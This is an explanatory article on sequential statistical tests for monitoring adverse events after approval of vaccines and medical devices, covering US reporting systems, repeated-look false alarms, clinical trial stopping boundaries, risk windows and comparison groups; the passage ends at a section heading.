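# Sequential hypothesis tests for monitoring adverse events in vaccines, medical devices and deployed AI systems

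## How vaccines and devices are watched after approval

Postmarketing surveillance is the monitoring of a medical product for harm after a regulator has approved it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves vaccines and medical devices and continues to monitor them afterwards. It shares the monitoring of vaccines with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Both agencies collect reports of adverse events, which are harmful occurrences after use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. A heart attack in the week after a flu shot is an adverse event, even if it would have happened without the shot.

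Adverse events arrive a few at a time, over months or years, and somebody has to decide when the count has become too high. Waiting for a lot of data delays the discovery of a harm, but a count that is tested every week will sooner or later look alarming by chance. Sequential hypothesis tests are designed for data that keep accumulating, and they set the threshold for an alarm high enough to allow for the repeated testing. US vaccine researchers have run them routinely since 2005. Developers of AI systems have a related problem, because some failures are so rare that they appear only after release, when very many people are using the system.

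### What a trial can miss

Suppose a vaccine causes a serious illness in 1 of every 100,000 people who receive it, and the trial before approval gives it to 30,000 people. Each person escapes the illness with probability 0.99999. The chance that the trial sees at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^30,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.26.

So about three in four such trials would see no cases. Even this overstates the chance of seeing one, because perhaps half the people in a real trial of 30,000 get a placebo. With 15,000 vaccinated, the chance of seeing at least one case drops to 14%. A trial would have to vaccinate about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

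One or two cases in a trial are weak evidence that a vaccine caused harm, because most illnesses that people suspect vaccines of causing also occur in unvaccinated people. A trial has to find clearly more cases in the vaccine group than in the placebo group. The National Academies' *Data Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025), a chapter of a review of the CDC's vaccine safety work, puts the practical limit of detection at about 1 event per 10,000 doses, because trials typically enrol 50,000 people or fewer and lack the statistical power to detect anything rarer. A harm that affects 1 in 100,000 people would still cause 500 cases if 50 million were vaccinated.

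### Waiting for reports

The CDC and FDA look for these cases partly through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from anyone, including patients and their families. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* explains that a report gives the vaccine, the date of vaccination, the date the adverse event began, the person's medical history, current illnesses and medicines, and some demographic details. The law requires health care providers and manufacturers to report certain events. Other reports are voluntary, and nobody counts the people who could have sent one but did not. Epidemiologists call this passive surveillance because it relies on people to file reports.

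To turn reports into a rate, an analyst needs the number of events and the number of people vaccinated, and VAERS lacks reliable figures for both. According to the official VAERS guide to interpreting the data, the system receives reports of only a small fraction of actual adverse events, though serious and unexpected ones are probably more likely to be reported than mild ones such as sore arms. The number of people vaccinated is usually missing. COVID-19 vaccines were the exception because the federal government required providers to record every dose, along with the recipient's age and sex, so analysts could calculate reports per dose. Even with dose counts, the National Academies note that underreporting should keep the reported rate below the normal rate of the illness, so a reported rate that approaches normal is already a reason to investigate further.

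The number of reports also changes for reasons unrelated to harm. Publicity about a side effect leads more people to report whatever happened to them after a vaccination, as the CDC acknowledges, and changes in the reporting rules can do the same. In October 2026 HHS, the department that includes both agencies, announced what it called actions to strengthen vaccine injury research and reporting (HHS, 2026). According to the physician Jake Scott's opinion piece for CIDRAP, *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the department proposes to pay physicians for reporting suspected vaccine injuries, says electronic health records will have to capture adverse events, and is making it possible to file a report from a phone. Scott objects that payment will increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not real injuries rise. That seems right, at least when comparing this year's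 count with last year's. Fuller reporting would still be useful, and Scott welcomes the easier filing, but it does not provide the missing number of people vaccinated.

A few VAERS reports can still be enough to start an inquiry when a rare and striking illness occurs soon after vaccination. In July 1999 the CDC published 15 VAERS reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another, in infants who had received RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. The CDC described this evidence as only suggestive, but recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk.

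The counterpart for medical devices is MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. Legal duties play a larger part here: manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must report suspected device-related deaths, injuries or malfunctions, each under somewhat different rules, while clinicians and patients may report if they wish. The FDA receives several hundred thousand device reports a year, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*. A report can hold the brand, model and lot number, codes for what went wrong with the device and with the patient, a written account, and a note on whether the manufacturer examined the device. It cannot show how many identical devices worked without trouble. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* therefore rules out using the reports to calculate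 event rates, to follow a rate over time or to compare one device with another. (The FDA has begun to merge its reporting databases, VAERS and MAUDE among them, into a single platform, which changes where the reports are and leaves these gaps as they were.)

### Searching the records

In active surveillance, investigators search the records that hospitals, clinics and insurers keep on everyone in a defined population. The records include people who stayed well after vaccination, so investigators know how many people were vaccinated.

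The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC set up in 1990, is the main US example for vaccines. CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)* lists 13 member health care organizations, 11 of which supply electronic health records. They cover more than 12 million people. Robert Davis, who worked on the system, describes its files first-hand in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (2013). One file records when each person was enrolled, others record vaccinations, medicines and procedures, and another records diagnoses from clinics, emergency departments and hospitals. A study number links each person's files, so an analyst can count how many one-year-olds received a particular vaccine and how many of them had a seizure 7 to 10 days later. For weekly monitoring, each organization keeps confidential records behind its own firewall and sends only five to ten variables, mainly counts by age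 and sex of people vaccinated and people who had the event.

The records are incomplete. A person vaccinated at a pharmacy outside the network looks unvaccinated if nobody files a claim. When the vaccination and the event carry the same date, the records often don't show which came first, which is a problem for studying anaphylaxis, an allergic reaction that can begin within minutes. The network's 12 million people can also be too few for studying rare events. If a tenth of them receive a new vaccine that harms 1 in 100,000 recipients, about 12 cases would be expected. For rarer events, the National Academies call for data on tens of millions of vaccinated people, often from several countries.

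Sentinel is the FDA's own large surveillance system. Congress ordered the FDA to build an active surveillance system in 2007, and the full version opened in 2016. It draws mainly on insurance claims, the bills that providers send to insurers. In October 2025 the Sentinel Initiative reported 1.5 billion person-years of records (one person followed for one year is one person-year) and 138.7 million members with both medical and drug coverage whose data were still accumulating. Claims show who was insured, for how long, what drugs pharmacies dispensed to them and what diagnoses their doctors billed for, but much less about how sick they were. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) acknowledges that this lack of clinical detail rules out some studies, and the FDA has been linking claims to health records to fill the gap.

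For devices, a third kind of source is the registry, a database that doctors fill in for every patient who has a certain procedure. The American College of Cardiology runs CathPCI, which covers cardiac catheterization and percutaneous coronary intervention, the opening of a narrowed heart artery through a thin tube, usually with a stent. It holds patients' characteristics, treatments and outcomes, according to the College's *hospital registries* page. Because it includes uneventful procedures as well as those that went badly, the registry has the denominator that MAUDE lacks, at least for hospitals that take part and submit all their cases. In 2014, more than 90% of US hospitals able to perform the procedure used CathPCI, and 70% of those submitted all their cases, Cardiovascular Business reported.

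### The statistical terms, on one example

Once investigators know how many people were exposed, they can calculate how many events to expect and compare that with how many they see. Suppose a health network has given a new vaccine to 200,000 people, and investigators are concerned about Bell's palsy, a usually temporary paralysis of one side of the face. They count cases in the six weeks after vaccination, which is the risk window. The normal rate comes from a comparator, in this case the network's records from earlier years, when 2 in every 100,000 people developed the condition in any six-week period.

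The expected count, the number of cases that would occur among the vaccinated if the vaccine added no risk, is 200,000 × 2/100,000 = 4. The relative risk is the event rate among the vaccinated divided by the rate expected without the vaccine. If 10 cases occur, the estimated relative risk is 10/4 = 2.5. The null hypothesis, the assumption the test may reject, is that the true relative risk is 1.

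Ten cases against an expected four might still be bad luck. When events are rare and independent of one another, their number varies around the expected count μ according to the Poisson distribution, under which the probability of exactly k events is e^(−μ)μ^k/k!. With μ = 4, nine or more cases would occur by chance 2.1% of the time. The investigators might therefore agree in advance to raise an alarm at nine. That alarm is a signal: a test statistic, here simply the count, has crossed its preset threshold. It is a reason to investigate and does not prove harm. (The CDC also uses the word more loosely, for any unusual pattern in VAERS reports.)

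The 2.1% is the type I error, or alpha, which is the probability of a signal when the product adds no risk. Power is the probability of a signal when the product adds a given amount of risk, and it depends heavily on that amount. If the vaccine triples the risk, the network should expect 12 cases, and the rule will produce a signal 84% of the time. If the vaccine only doubles the risk, power falls to 41%.

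The investigators have two obvious ways to do better, and both cost something.

| Rule | Signal when the vaccine adds no risk | Signal when it doubles the risk | Signal when it triples the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test after 200,000 people, threshold 9 cases | 2.1% | 41% | 84% |
| Test after 200,000 people, threshold 7 cases | 11% | 69% | 95% |
| Test after 400,000 people, threshold 14 cases | 3.4% | 73% | 99% |

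Lowering the threshold to seven catches more real harms but produces five times as many false alarms. A false alarm about a vaccine can halt a useful program or frighten people away from it. Waiting until another 200,000 people are vaccinated keeps false alarms rare and raises the test's power, but if the vaccine does double the risk, on average four of those extra people will get Bell's palsy because of it. Any choice of threshold involves a tradeoff between missing a harm, finding it late and raising a false alarm. Only more data per week would reduce all three problems, which is the main argument for large networks.

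Each row of the table also assumes a single look, or one test of all the data so far. A network that tested the count every week and stopped at the first high value would raise more false alarms than the table shows. Its type I error would have to include the chance of a false alarm at any of those looks.

### Rapid cycle analysis

Two episodes pushed US agencies to check safety data more often. Over 500,000 infants had received at least one dose of RotaShield by the time its manufacturer withdrew it. In 2004 the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) left the market because of heart risks that some researchers argued had been visible up to four years earlier. In 2003 investigators at the CDC and the Vaccine Safety Datalink had already tested a faster system by replaying the network's historical records as if each week's counts had just come in. Davis recalls that the method detected the link between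 RotaShield and intussusception fairly easily. The Datalink began using it routinely in 2005 under the name rapid cycle analysis. Rapid cycle analysis applies sequential tests, usually weekly, to a short list of events chosen beforehand from trial results, early VAERS reports and published concerns.

The method is still used mainly for vaccines and mainly in the United States. In their review *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), who work for the vaccine maker Pfizer, found 18 vaccine studies that used it, published between January 2018 and July 2024. Seventeen were from the United States, and half used the Datalink. The reviewers' search found no use of the method on other medicines. They attribute this to vaccines being unusually well suited to it, since exposure is brief, the suspected harms mostly appear within a definite window, and millions of healthy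 people may be vaccinated within months. A drug that people take for years and that might slowly damage the kidneys has none of these advantages.

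## Why repeated looks at the data raise false alarms

Suppose the network monitoring Bell's palsy tests after 200,000 people, with its threshold of 9 cases, and again after 400,000, with its threshold of 14. The type I error is 2.1% for the first test alone and 3.4% for the second alone. With both tests, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 4.5%.

The chance of a false alarm at either look is also less than the sum of the chances at each look, 5.5%, because the second count includes every case in the first. A network that reaches 9 cases by chance needs only 5 more to reach 14, and it should expect 4 more anyway. About half (48%) of the false alarms at the first look would therefore recur at the second, and the sum counts these twice.

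### How fast the error grows

Statisticians study many looks together using a standardized score, z. For a count of rare events, z is the observed count minus the expected count, divided by the square root of the expected count. The usual 5% test raises an alarm when z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96, which happens 5% of the time when there is plenty of data and no added risk. In 1969 Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe showed how the error rate rises when this test is repeated as data accumulate. The University of Washington lecture *Interim Monitoring* (2023) lists the error rates for equally spaced looks alongside those for independent looks.

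| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm | The same chance if looks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

The last column is 1 − 0.95^k for k looks, a formula that assumes each look is a separate experiment. *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing* (Albers, 2019) points out that a test after 25 measurements largely reuses the 24 from the previous test. The correlation between the z statistics at two looks is √(n₁/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the amounts of data at the earlier and later looks. In a year of weekly looks with data arriving at a steady rate, the correlation between weeks 51 and 52 is 0.99, so the last look almost repeats the one before. Looks after 10 people and after 10,000 have a correlation of only 0.03, so the error rate for that pair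 is close to the formula's value for two looks.

So the number of looks matters less than how much the data grow between the first look and the last. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulated survey experiment with no real effect, in which the analyst tested after every 10 respondents from 100 to 2,500. The false-positive rate over these 241 looks was about 35%, only ten percentage points above the rate for 20 looks in the table.

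### Why a fixed threshold eventually fails

The false alarm rate rises with each additional look at the data. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives a rate of 37% for 100 looks, 53% for 1,000 and 100% for infinitely many.

The certainty at the end of that list follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. Consider a running total of independent chance fluctuations, each as likely to go up as down. After n observations, its typical distance from zero is proportional to √n, and dividing the total by √n gives z. But the total's largest swings grow slightly faster than √n, roughly as √(2n log log n), so z will eventually cross any threshold an investigator chooses if the data continue forever, even when nothing is wrong. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) pointed out that an "unscrupulous experimenter" who may stop at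 will can therefore get any true null hypothesis rejected. Robbins added that this matters even when nobody is dishonest, since the experimenter and the statistician are often the same person.

"At some point" can be a very long way off. The factor √(2 log log n) is 1.97 at a thousand observations and only 2.46 at a billion. A surveillance program that ends after two years has an error rate below 100%, and its statisticians can calculate that rate and correct for it. If a program has no end date, its threshold for z has to rise as the data accumulate. (Anytime-valid tests, whose type I error holds however often one looks, meet this requirement.)

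A false crossing often doesn't last. In one of the simulations by Albers, the difference between two identical groups first became statistically significant at 42 measurements per group, lost significance at 43, and was far from significant at 150. An investigator who stopped at 42 would not have seen the difference lose significance.

### What Bonferroni's correction wastes

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm equally among the looks. Five looks at 1% each give a total chance of at most 5%, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This is Bonferroni's inequality, and it holds however the looks are correlated.

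When the results of successive looks are strongly correlated, adding up their error rates gives a total that is much too high. For five equally spaced looks at 1% each, the sum is 5%, but the University of Washington lecture gives the true error rate as 3.3%. Ten looks at 1% each have a true error rate of 4.7%, so a trial that plans ten looks can use 1% at each, as Pocock recommended, and stay below 5% overall. Bonferroni's correction would allow only 0.5% at each look. McPherson had already given clinicians a threshold close to Pocock's, 1.07%, in a two-page note in 1974. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) tell the history of that note in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

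Leaving part of the error allowance unused reduces power. Suppose a single test at the end would detect a real effect 90% of the time. With 20 looks, Bonferroni's correction raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to 3.02, and the power of the last look on its own falls to 59%. Pocock's exact calculation for 20 looks gives a threshold of 2.67 and a power of 71% at that look. Some loss is unavoidable with frequent looks, but the additional 12 points lost with Bonferroni only bring the error rate below the intended level. With 52 weekly looks, the Bonferroni threshold is 3.30, and the last look has less than an even chance of detecting the effect. Earlier looks add some power in all these cases, but Bonferroni still corrects in full for each weekly test, even though it nearly repeats the previous week's.

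### Three boundaries from clinical trials

Statisticians first encountered this problem in clinical trials. A board of outside experts usually reviews the results several times during a trial, and may recommend stopping if one treatment is clearly better or is doing harm. For these reviews, statisticians developed boundaries, which set a threshold for z at each look so that the overall probability of a false alarm equals the intended figure.

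The table compares them for five equally spaced looks with a total error of 5%. Trials usually test in both directions, so the chance of a false alarm about harm is half of that, or 2.5%.

| Look | Share of data | Bonferroni | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Lan–DeMets, O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.58 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.58 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.68 |
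| 4 | 80% | 2.58 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.58 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.03 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts very high and ends close to the 1.96 used for a single test. Suppose the expected number of Bell's palsy cases rises by 4 with each look, from 4 at the first to 20 at the last. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary then corresponds to about 9 cases more than expected at every look. Pocock's corresponds to about 5 more than expected at the first look and 11 more at the last.

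A small early surplus can be due to chance, even when it is statistically significant. In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial of two equally good treatments. With 143 participants in each group, one group had 45 successes and the other had 29, a significant difference at the 5% level. By the end of the trial the gap was again 16 people, which was unremarkable among so many more participants.

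However, high early thresholds delay the discovery of real effects. Course notes from the University of Athens compare two designs that each have 90% power by the fifth look. Pocock's boundary detects the effect by the second look 47% of the time, compared with 13% for O'Brien and Fleming's. But Pocock's boundary requires a maximum trial size 21% larger than that of a trial with a single test, compared with 3% larger for O'Brien and Fleming's.

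The choice of boundary can also change a trial's conclusion. Pocock applied the flat boundary to a lymphoma trial in which tumors shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on another. At the fifth and last look, z was 2.06, below the flat boundary of 2.41, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive". The same z would have crossed O'Brien and Fleming's threshold of 2.04. The protocol has to name the boundary beforehand because an investigator who picked it after seeing the data could have reached either conclusion.

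Both designs also fix the number and spacing of the looks in advance, but real boards don't keep to such a schedule. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested propranolol in 3,837 patients, used O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. Its board stopped the trial almost a year early, at the sixth of seven planned looks, when z was 2.82 against a threshold of 2.23. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, recall the later criticism that the board had met by the calendar, although the number of deaths between meetings varied, and that nobody could say what the thresholds would have been if it had called an extra meeting.

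Lan and DeMets's answer was alpha spending, a plan that fixes how much of the total error a trial may have used by the time it has collected any given fraction of its data. For a one-sided error of 2.5%, the plan that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is

α(t) = 2[1 − Φ(2.24/√t)],

where t is the fraction of the data collected so far and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The University of Washington lecture applies it to a trial that expects 200 deaths. Suppose the board first meets after 58 deaths, so that t is 0.29. The formula allows a cumulative error of 0.003%, which gives a threshold of 4.00. If the next meeting comes after 110 deaths, the allowance has risen to 0.25%. A computer then finds the threshold, 2.81, that brings the chance of a crossing at either meeting to exactly that figure. At 200 deaths the full 2.5% is available and the threshold is 1.97.

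Because each threshold depends only on the looks so far, a board can add a look without revising its earlier decisions. In an example from the University of Athens, an extra look three-quarters of the way through raises the final threshold from 2.14 to 2.24. A board could misuse this freedom by meeting more often when the results approach the threshold. DeMets and Lan report that this has very little effect on the false alarm rate with the usual plans, though the worst possible abuse of a badly chosen plan could double it.

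The plan does need an estimate of the eventual amount of data, since t is a fraction of that total. The designers of the beta-blocker trial expected 628 deaths, but the later estimate was around 400, according to the University of Wisconsin's *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996).

### How surveillance differs from a trial

Repeated looks raise the false alarm rate after approval just as they do in a trial, but the data no longer come from randomized groups, which differ only by chance apart from the treatment. People who choose to be vaccinated may differ from the comparator group in age, health or how often they see a doctor, and no threshold corrects for those differences. Errors in the expected rate can also cause false alarms. Suppose old records understate the normal rate of an illness by 10%. If a monitoring network expects 4 cases,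 the error hardly matters. If it expects 400, it will see about 440 even if the vaccine does no harm, giving a z-score of about 2. More data make this kind of false alarm more likely. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* treats systematic error as a reason, separate from repeated testing, why the true error rate can differ from its target.

The trial boundaries are inaccurate for rare events because they assume that z follows the normal distribution. When the expected count is 4, Pocock's threshold of 2.41 is reached at 9 cases. The chance of a false alarm there is 0.8% under the normal distribution, but the exact Poisson probability is 2.1%. Surveillance statisticians therefore calculate thresholds directly from counts, as in MaxSPRT, the test that vaccine programs commonly use.

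The data also arrive irregularly. Uptake of a new vaccine may surge and then stall, so analysts don't know the size of the next batch or the final total. Alpha-spending plans can handle uneven batches, but they assume that earlier data don't change. In *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, Silva and Maro (2026) stress that health records violate this assumption, because doctors revise diagnoses and audits remove cases that an earlier test already counted.

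A false positive in a trial of a treatment's benefits can put a useless treatment into general use, so the trial's monitoring board has reason to wait for convincing evidence. In surveillance, a false signal leads first to an investigation, while a late one leaves more people exposed to a harmful product. According to Silva and Maro, analysts usually fix the type I error and the power, then choose the plan with the shortest expected time to signal. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is poorly suited to that goal because it makes an early signal almost impossible.

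DeMets and Lan report that the board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped it with less than 10% of the expected events observed, because drugs meant to steady the heartbeat were proving harmful. They add that the trial's spending plan was less conservative early on than O'Brien and Fleming's. At 10% of the data, the University of Wisconsin program gives an O'Brien–Fleming type of threshold of 6.99.

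Silva and Maro note that, for a fixed type I error and a fixed maximum amount of data, power is lowest when investigators test after every single event. Investigators who test weekly give up some chance of ever detecting a small risk to detect a large one sooner.

### Many looks are not the same as many outcomes

The example so far tests repeatedly for one outcome, Bell's palsy, but safety programs test for many outcomes at once. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* describes monthly sequential tests of 15 health outcomes in American children. A sequential test with a 5% type I error keeps the chance of a false signal at 5% for each outcome over all the months together, but it doesn't correct for testing 15 outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false signal, the chance of at least one false signal would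 be 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. Testing each age group or vaccine brand separately would raise it further.

The independence formula is roughly right across outcomes, at least for unrelated illnesses, because a chance surplus of seizures barely changes the probability of a surplus of appendicitis. For the same reason, Bonferroni's correction is only slightly conservative. Dividing 5% among 15 independent outcomes gives a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm. A program can therefore correct for both repeated looks and multiple outcomes by running a sequential test for each outcome at a type I error of 0.33%.

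It is less clear whether investigators should use stricter thresholds when they test several outcomes. These would reduce the power to detect each harm, and how strict they are depends on which tests investigators count together. Albers notes that this choice has no obvious answer. Pocock suggested that trials give one outcome priority and use the others as an informal check. That suits a cancer trial mainly concerned with survival, but it suits vaccine safety less well because any of the 15 outcomes could be the real harm. Investigators could instead keep the false-alarm rate at 5% for each outcome and accept an average of 0.75 false signals per harmless vaccine across the 15 outcomes, but they would need to be able to check signals quickly.

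## Choosing the event, the time window and the comparison group

Monitoring more outcomes produces more false signals, which is one reason to keep the list short. Before the first look at the data, investigators must also decide which diagnoses count as a case, how soon after vaccination a case must occur, and which comparison group supplies the expected rate. If they made these decisions after seeing the data, the calculated type I error would no longer hold.

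### Which events to monitor

In 2005 the Vaccine Safety Datalink began weekly monitoring of Menactra, a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) describes how the team chose its events. Each had to be serious, clearly defined and plausible as a result of vaccination. It also had to have appeared in passive reports, so that the tests checked an existing suspicion. Seizures, unlike dizziness, have fairly clear diagnostic criteria, and earlier pilot work suggested that vague outcomes would cause false signals. Facial paralysis and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a usually temporary form of paralysis, were the two events that met all the conditions.

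Sudden illnesses suit this kind of monitoring best. When an illness develops slowly, someone has to read the medical records to see whether it began before vaccination. How common the illness is also matters. Lieu and colleagues thought their system could detect events that affect roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000 people. Guillain-Barré syndrome is much rarer than that, so with the 120,000 doses they had observed, they could detect only a very large increase.

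### Diagnosis codes and earlier cases

Analysts find cases by searching records for diagnosis codes, which can be wrong or out of date. Hanson, Goddard and colleagues (2022), in *Incidence of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the Vaccine Safety Datalink*, searched only emergency department and hospital records, and counted a case only if the code was new to that person's record. Reviewers then read the charts of all 100 people with a code in the 84 days after vaccination and confirmed only 47 cases. The other 53 people included 19 who had a history of the syndrome but no new symptoms, 13 who did not have it, and 3 who had fallen ill before they were vaccinated.

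False cases make a real increase in risk look smaller. Suppose a network expects 4 coded cases, of which 2 are false. If the vaccine triples the risk, the real cases rise from 2 to 6 while the false ones stay at 2. The total is then 8, twice the expected count, so the risk appears only to have doubled.

Chart review takes time, so some programs rely on diagnosis codes and use a rule to try to exclude old cases. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replayed the country's vaccination campaign month by month using national insurance claims. The researchers set a "clean period" for each illness and counted a diagnosis as new only if the person had gone that long without one. Investigators have to apply the same rule when they calculate the normal rate. If they removed old cases only from the vaccinated group, they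 would lower the observed count but not the expected one, and could hide a risk.

### How long the risk window should be

In the earlier example of the network monitoring Bell's palsy, 400,000 people were vaccinated and 8 cases were expected in six weeks. Suppose the vaccine triples the risk, but only for the first 14 days. The table compares three risk windows for a single test, using the lowest threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm below 2%.

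| Risk window | Expected count with no added risk | Average count with the added risk | Relative risk | Threshold | Chance of a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.3 | 4 | 3.0 | 5 | 37% |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 8 | 3.0 | 7 | 69% |
| 42 days | 8 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 15 | 36% |

The 42-day window includes four weeks of ordinary cases, which dilute the excess. The 7-day window gives the correct relative risk but misses half of the excess cases. Either window roughly halves the chance of a signal.

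A narrow window is a bigger problem when the comparison comes from later days in the same vaccinated people. If investigators compared days 1–7 with days 8–42 in this example, the comparison period would include a week of raised risk, and the relative risk would appear to be 2.1 instead of 3.

Hanson and colleagues used two windows, 21 and 42 days, for Guillain-Barré syndrome after the Janssen vaccine. They confirmed nine cases with onset in the first 21 days and only one in the next 21, so the rate was 32.4 per 100,000 person-years in the shorter window and 18.0 in the longer one. They included the 42-day window because studies of the syndrome often use it. The 21-day window gave earlier results and avoided a bias with the mRNA vaccines, whose second dose comes only a few weeks after the first. Using both windows is a reasonable precaution when nobody knows how long a risk lasts, but it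 adds another test.

### Historical rates and the Poisson model

The quickest way to get an expected count is from past records. Investigators divide people into groups, usually by age and sex, and add up

expected count = Σ (person-time in the risk window × past rate for that group).

For Guillain-Barré syndrome, Lieu and colleagues used a rate of 1.4 cases per 100,000 person-years. Over 42 days, that is about 0.16 cases per 100,000 people, or 0.19 cases after 119,972 doses. They reported 0.18 expected cases and observed none. For facial paralysis, they expected 7.50 cases and observed 7.

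This design leads to a Poisson model because it treats the expected count as known and only the count among vaccinated people as varying by chance. The model ignores uncertainty in the past rate, which can be considerable if the rate is based on few cases.

Historical rates let monitoring begin with the first dose, and very few cases can be enough for a signal. By week 12 of the Menactra study, 0.083 cases of thrombocytopenia (a low level of the blood cells that help clotting) were expected and one had occurred. Lieu and colleagues calculated that a second case would have crossed the threshold.

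Past rates may not fit the people vaccinated now. Age is the easiest difference to correct. In 2019 Jeong and colleagues found 382 heart attacks per 100,000 person-years among Koreans aged 65 and over, compared with 114 in the whole population they studied. If a program gave a harmless vaccine only to people in this age group and compared their heart attacks with the overall rate, the vaccine would appear to more than triple the risk.

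Changes over time are harder to correct, as the Datalink's 2003 pilot on old records showed. The pilot detected the risk of intussusception from RotaShield, the withdrawn rotavirus vaccine, after 2,589 doses. (When Lieu and colleagues later replayed the episode with a newer test, the signal came in May 1999, about when the VAERS reports were first attracting attention.)

The pilot also compared two whooping cough vaccines. Trials had led the team to expect fewer seizures with the newer, acellular vaccine than with the older whole-cell one, but the system first indicated the opposite, to the team's "consternation", as Davis recalls. The health plans had probably become better at collecting diagnoses, so recorded seizure rates were rising just as the newer vaccine replaced the older one. If a vaccine cuts seizures by a third but the share of seizures recorded doubles, the recorded rate still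 rises by a third. After the team controlled for the time trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

A falling background rate can also hide a harm. The Korean heart attack rate for people aged 65 and over fell to 318 in 2020, during the pandemic. If the background rate had stayed there once vaccination began, a vaccine that raised the risk by 20% would have brought the observed rate back to its 2019 level, and a comparison with 2019 would have shown no increase.

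Jeong and colleagues used the lower of the 2018 and 2019 rates for each age group, which makes the test more sensitive but more prone to false signals. For myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, the 2019 rate among people aged 18 to 39 was 42% higher than the 2018 rate they used. When they allowed for monthly trends, two of their signals for anaphylaxis disappeared, but those for myocarditis remained. But they warn that reports from abroad may have made Korean doctors more willing to diagnose myocarditis, and rates from before the pandemic can't correct for that.

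### Concurrent comparators and the binomial model

Investigators can avoid many of these trends by comparing vaccinated people with others during the same period. Suppose the vaccinated group contributes T₁ person-days in the risk window and the comparators contribute T₀. If the normal rate is λ and the vaccine multiplies it by r, the two groups should have rλT₁ and λT₀ cases on average. When a case occurs in either group, the probability that it belongs to the vaccinated group is

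p = rλT₁ / (rλT₁ + λT₀) = rT₁ / (rT₁ + T₀).

The normal rate λ cancels out, so investigators don't need to know it. If the vaccine adds no risk, r is 1 and p is T₁/(T₁ + T₀), which is the null probability. Each case is then like a toss of a coin with a known bias, so the number of vaccinated cases in a given total follows the binomial distribution. The null probability is 1/2 with one comparator for each vaccinated person, and 1/4 with three. If the vaccine doubled the risk, the probability with one comparator would rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

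In their second analysis of Menactra, Lieu and colleagues matched each vaccinated adolescent with one who had a preventive visit without receiving the vaccine. Matching strictly by age, sex, health plan and week left about half the vaccinated group without a match. The team therefore accepted visits up to eight weeks apart, ages up to two years apart and, where necessary, the other sex or a different plan. These looser criteria matched 99% of the vaccinated group. Facial paralysis occurred in 5 vaccinated adolescents and 6 controls, nearly the even split expected if the vaccine did not affect the risk.

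This design needs more cases than the historical one to produce a signal. For facial paralysis, it would have taken at least five cases among the vaccinated, with none among the controls.

Matching by date also doesn't make the two groups alike. There were 12 seizures in the vaccinated group and 20 among the controls. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable to the vaccine 11% of the time, but the controls may also have been less healthy, perhaps because some adolescents missed the vaccine when they were unwell. That would make the vaccine look safer than it is. (Lieu and colleagues suggest in their discussion that the controls were healthier, which contradicts their counts.)

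For COVID-19 vaccines, the Datalink tried to remove this bias by including only people who had chosen to be vaccinated. *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* compared people 1 to 21 days after a dose with similar people who, on the same calendar day, were 22 to 42 days past their most recent dose.

The drawback appears when many people are vaccinated within a few weeks, because nearly all of them are in the risk window at once and few have reached the comparison window. Suppose nine cases occur, all in the risk window. If the two windows contain equal numbers of people, the chance of this with a harmless vaccine is (1/2)^9, or 0.2%. If 90% of the people are in the risk window, the chance is 0.9^9, or 39%, so the nine cases are almost no evidence of harm.

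### Comparing two periods in the same person

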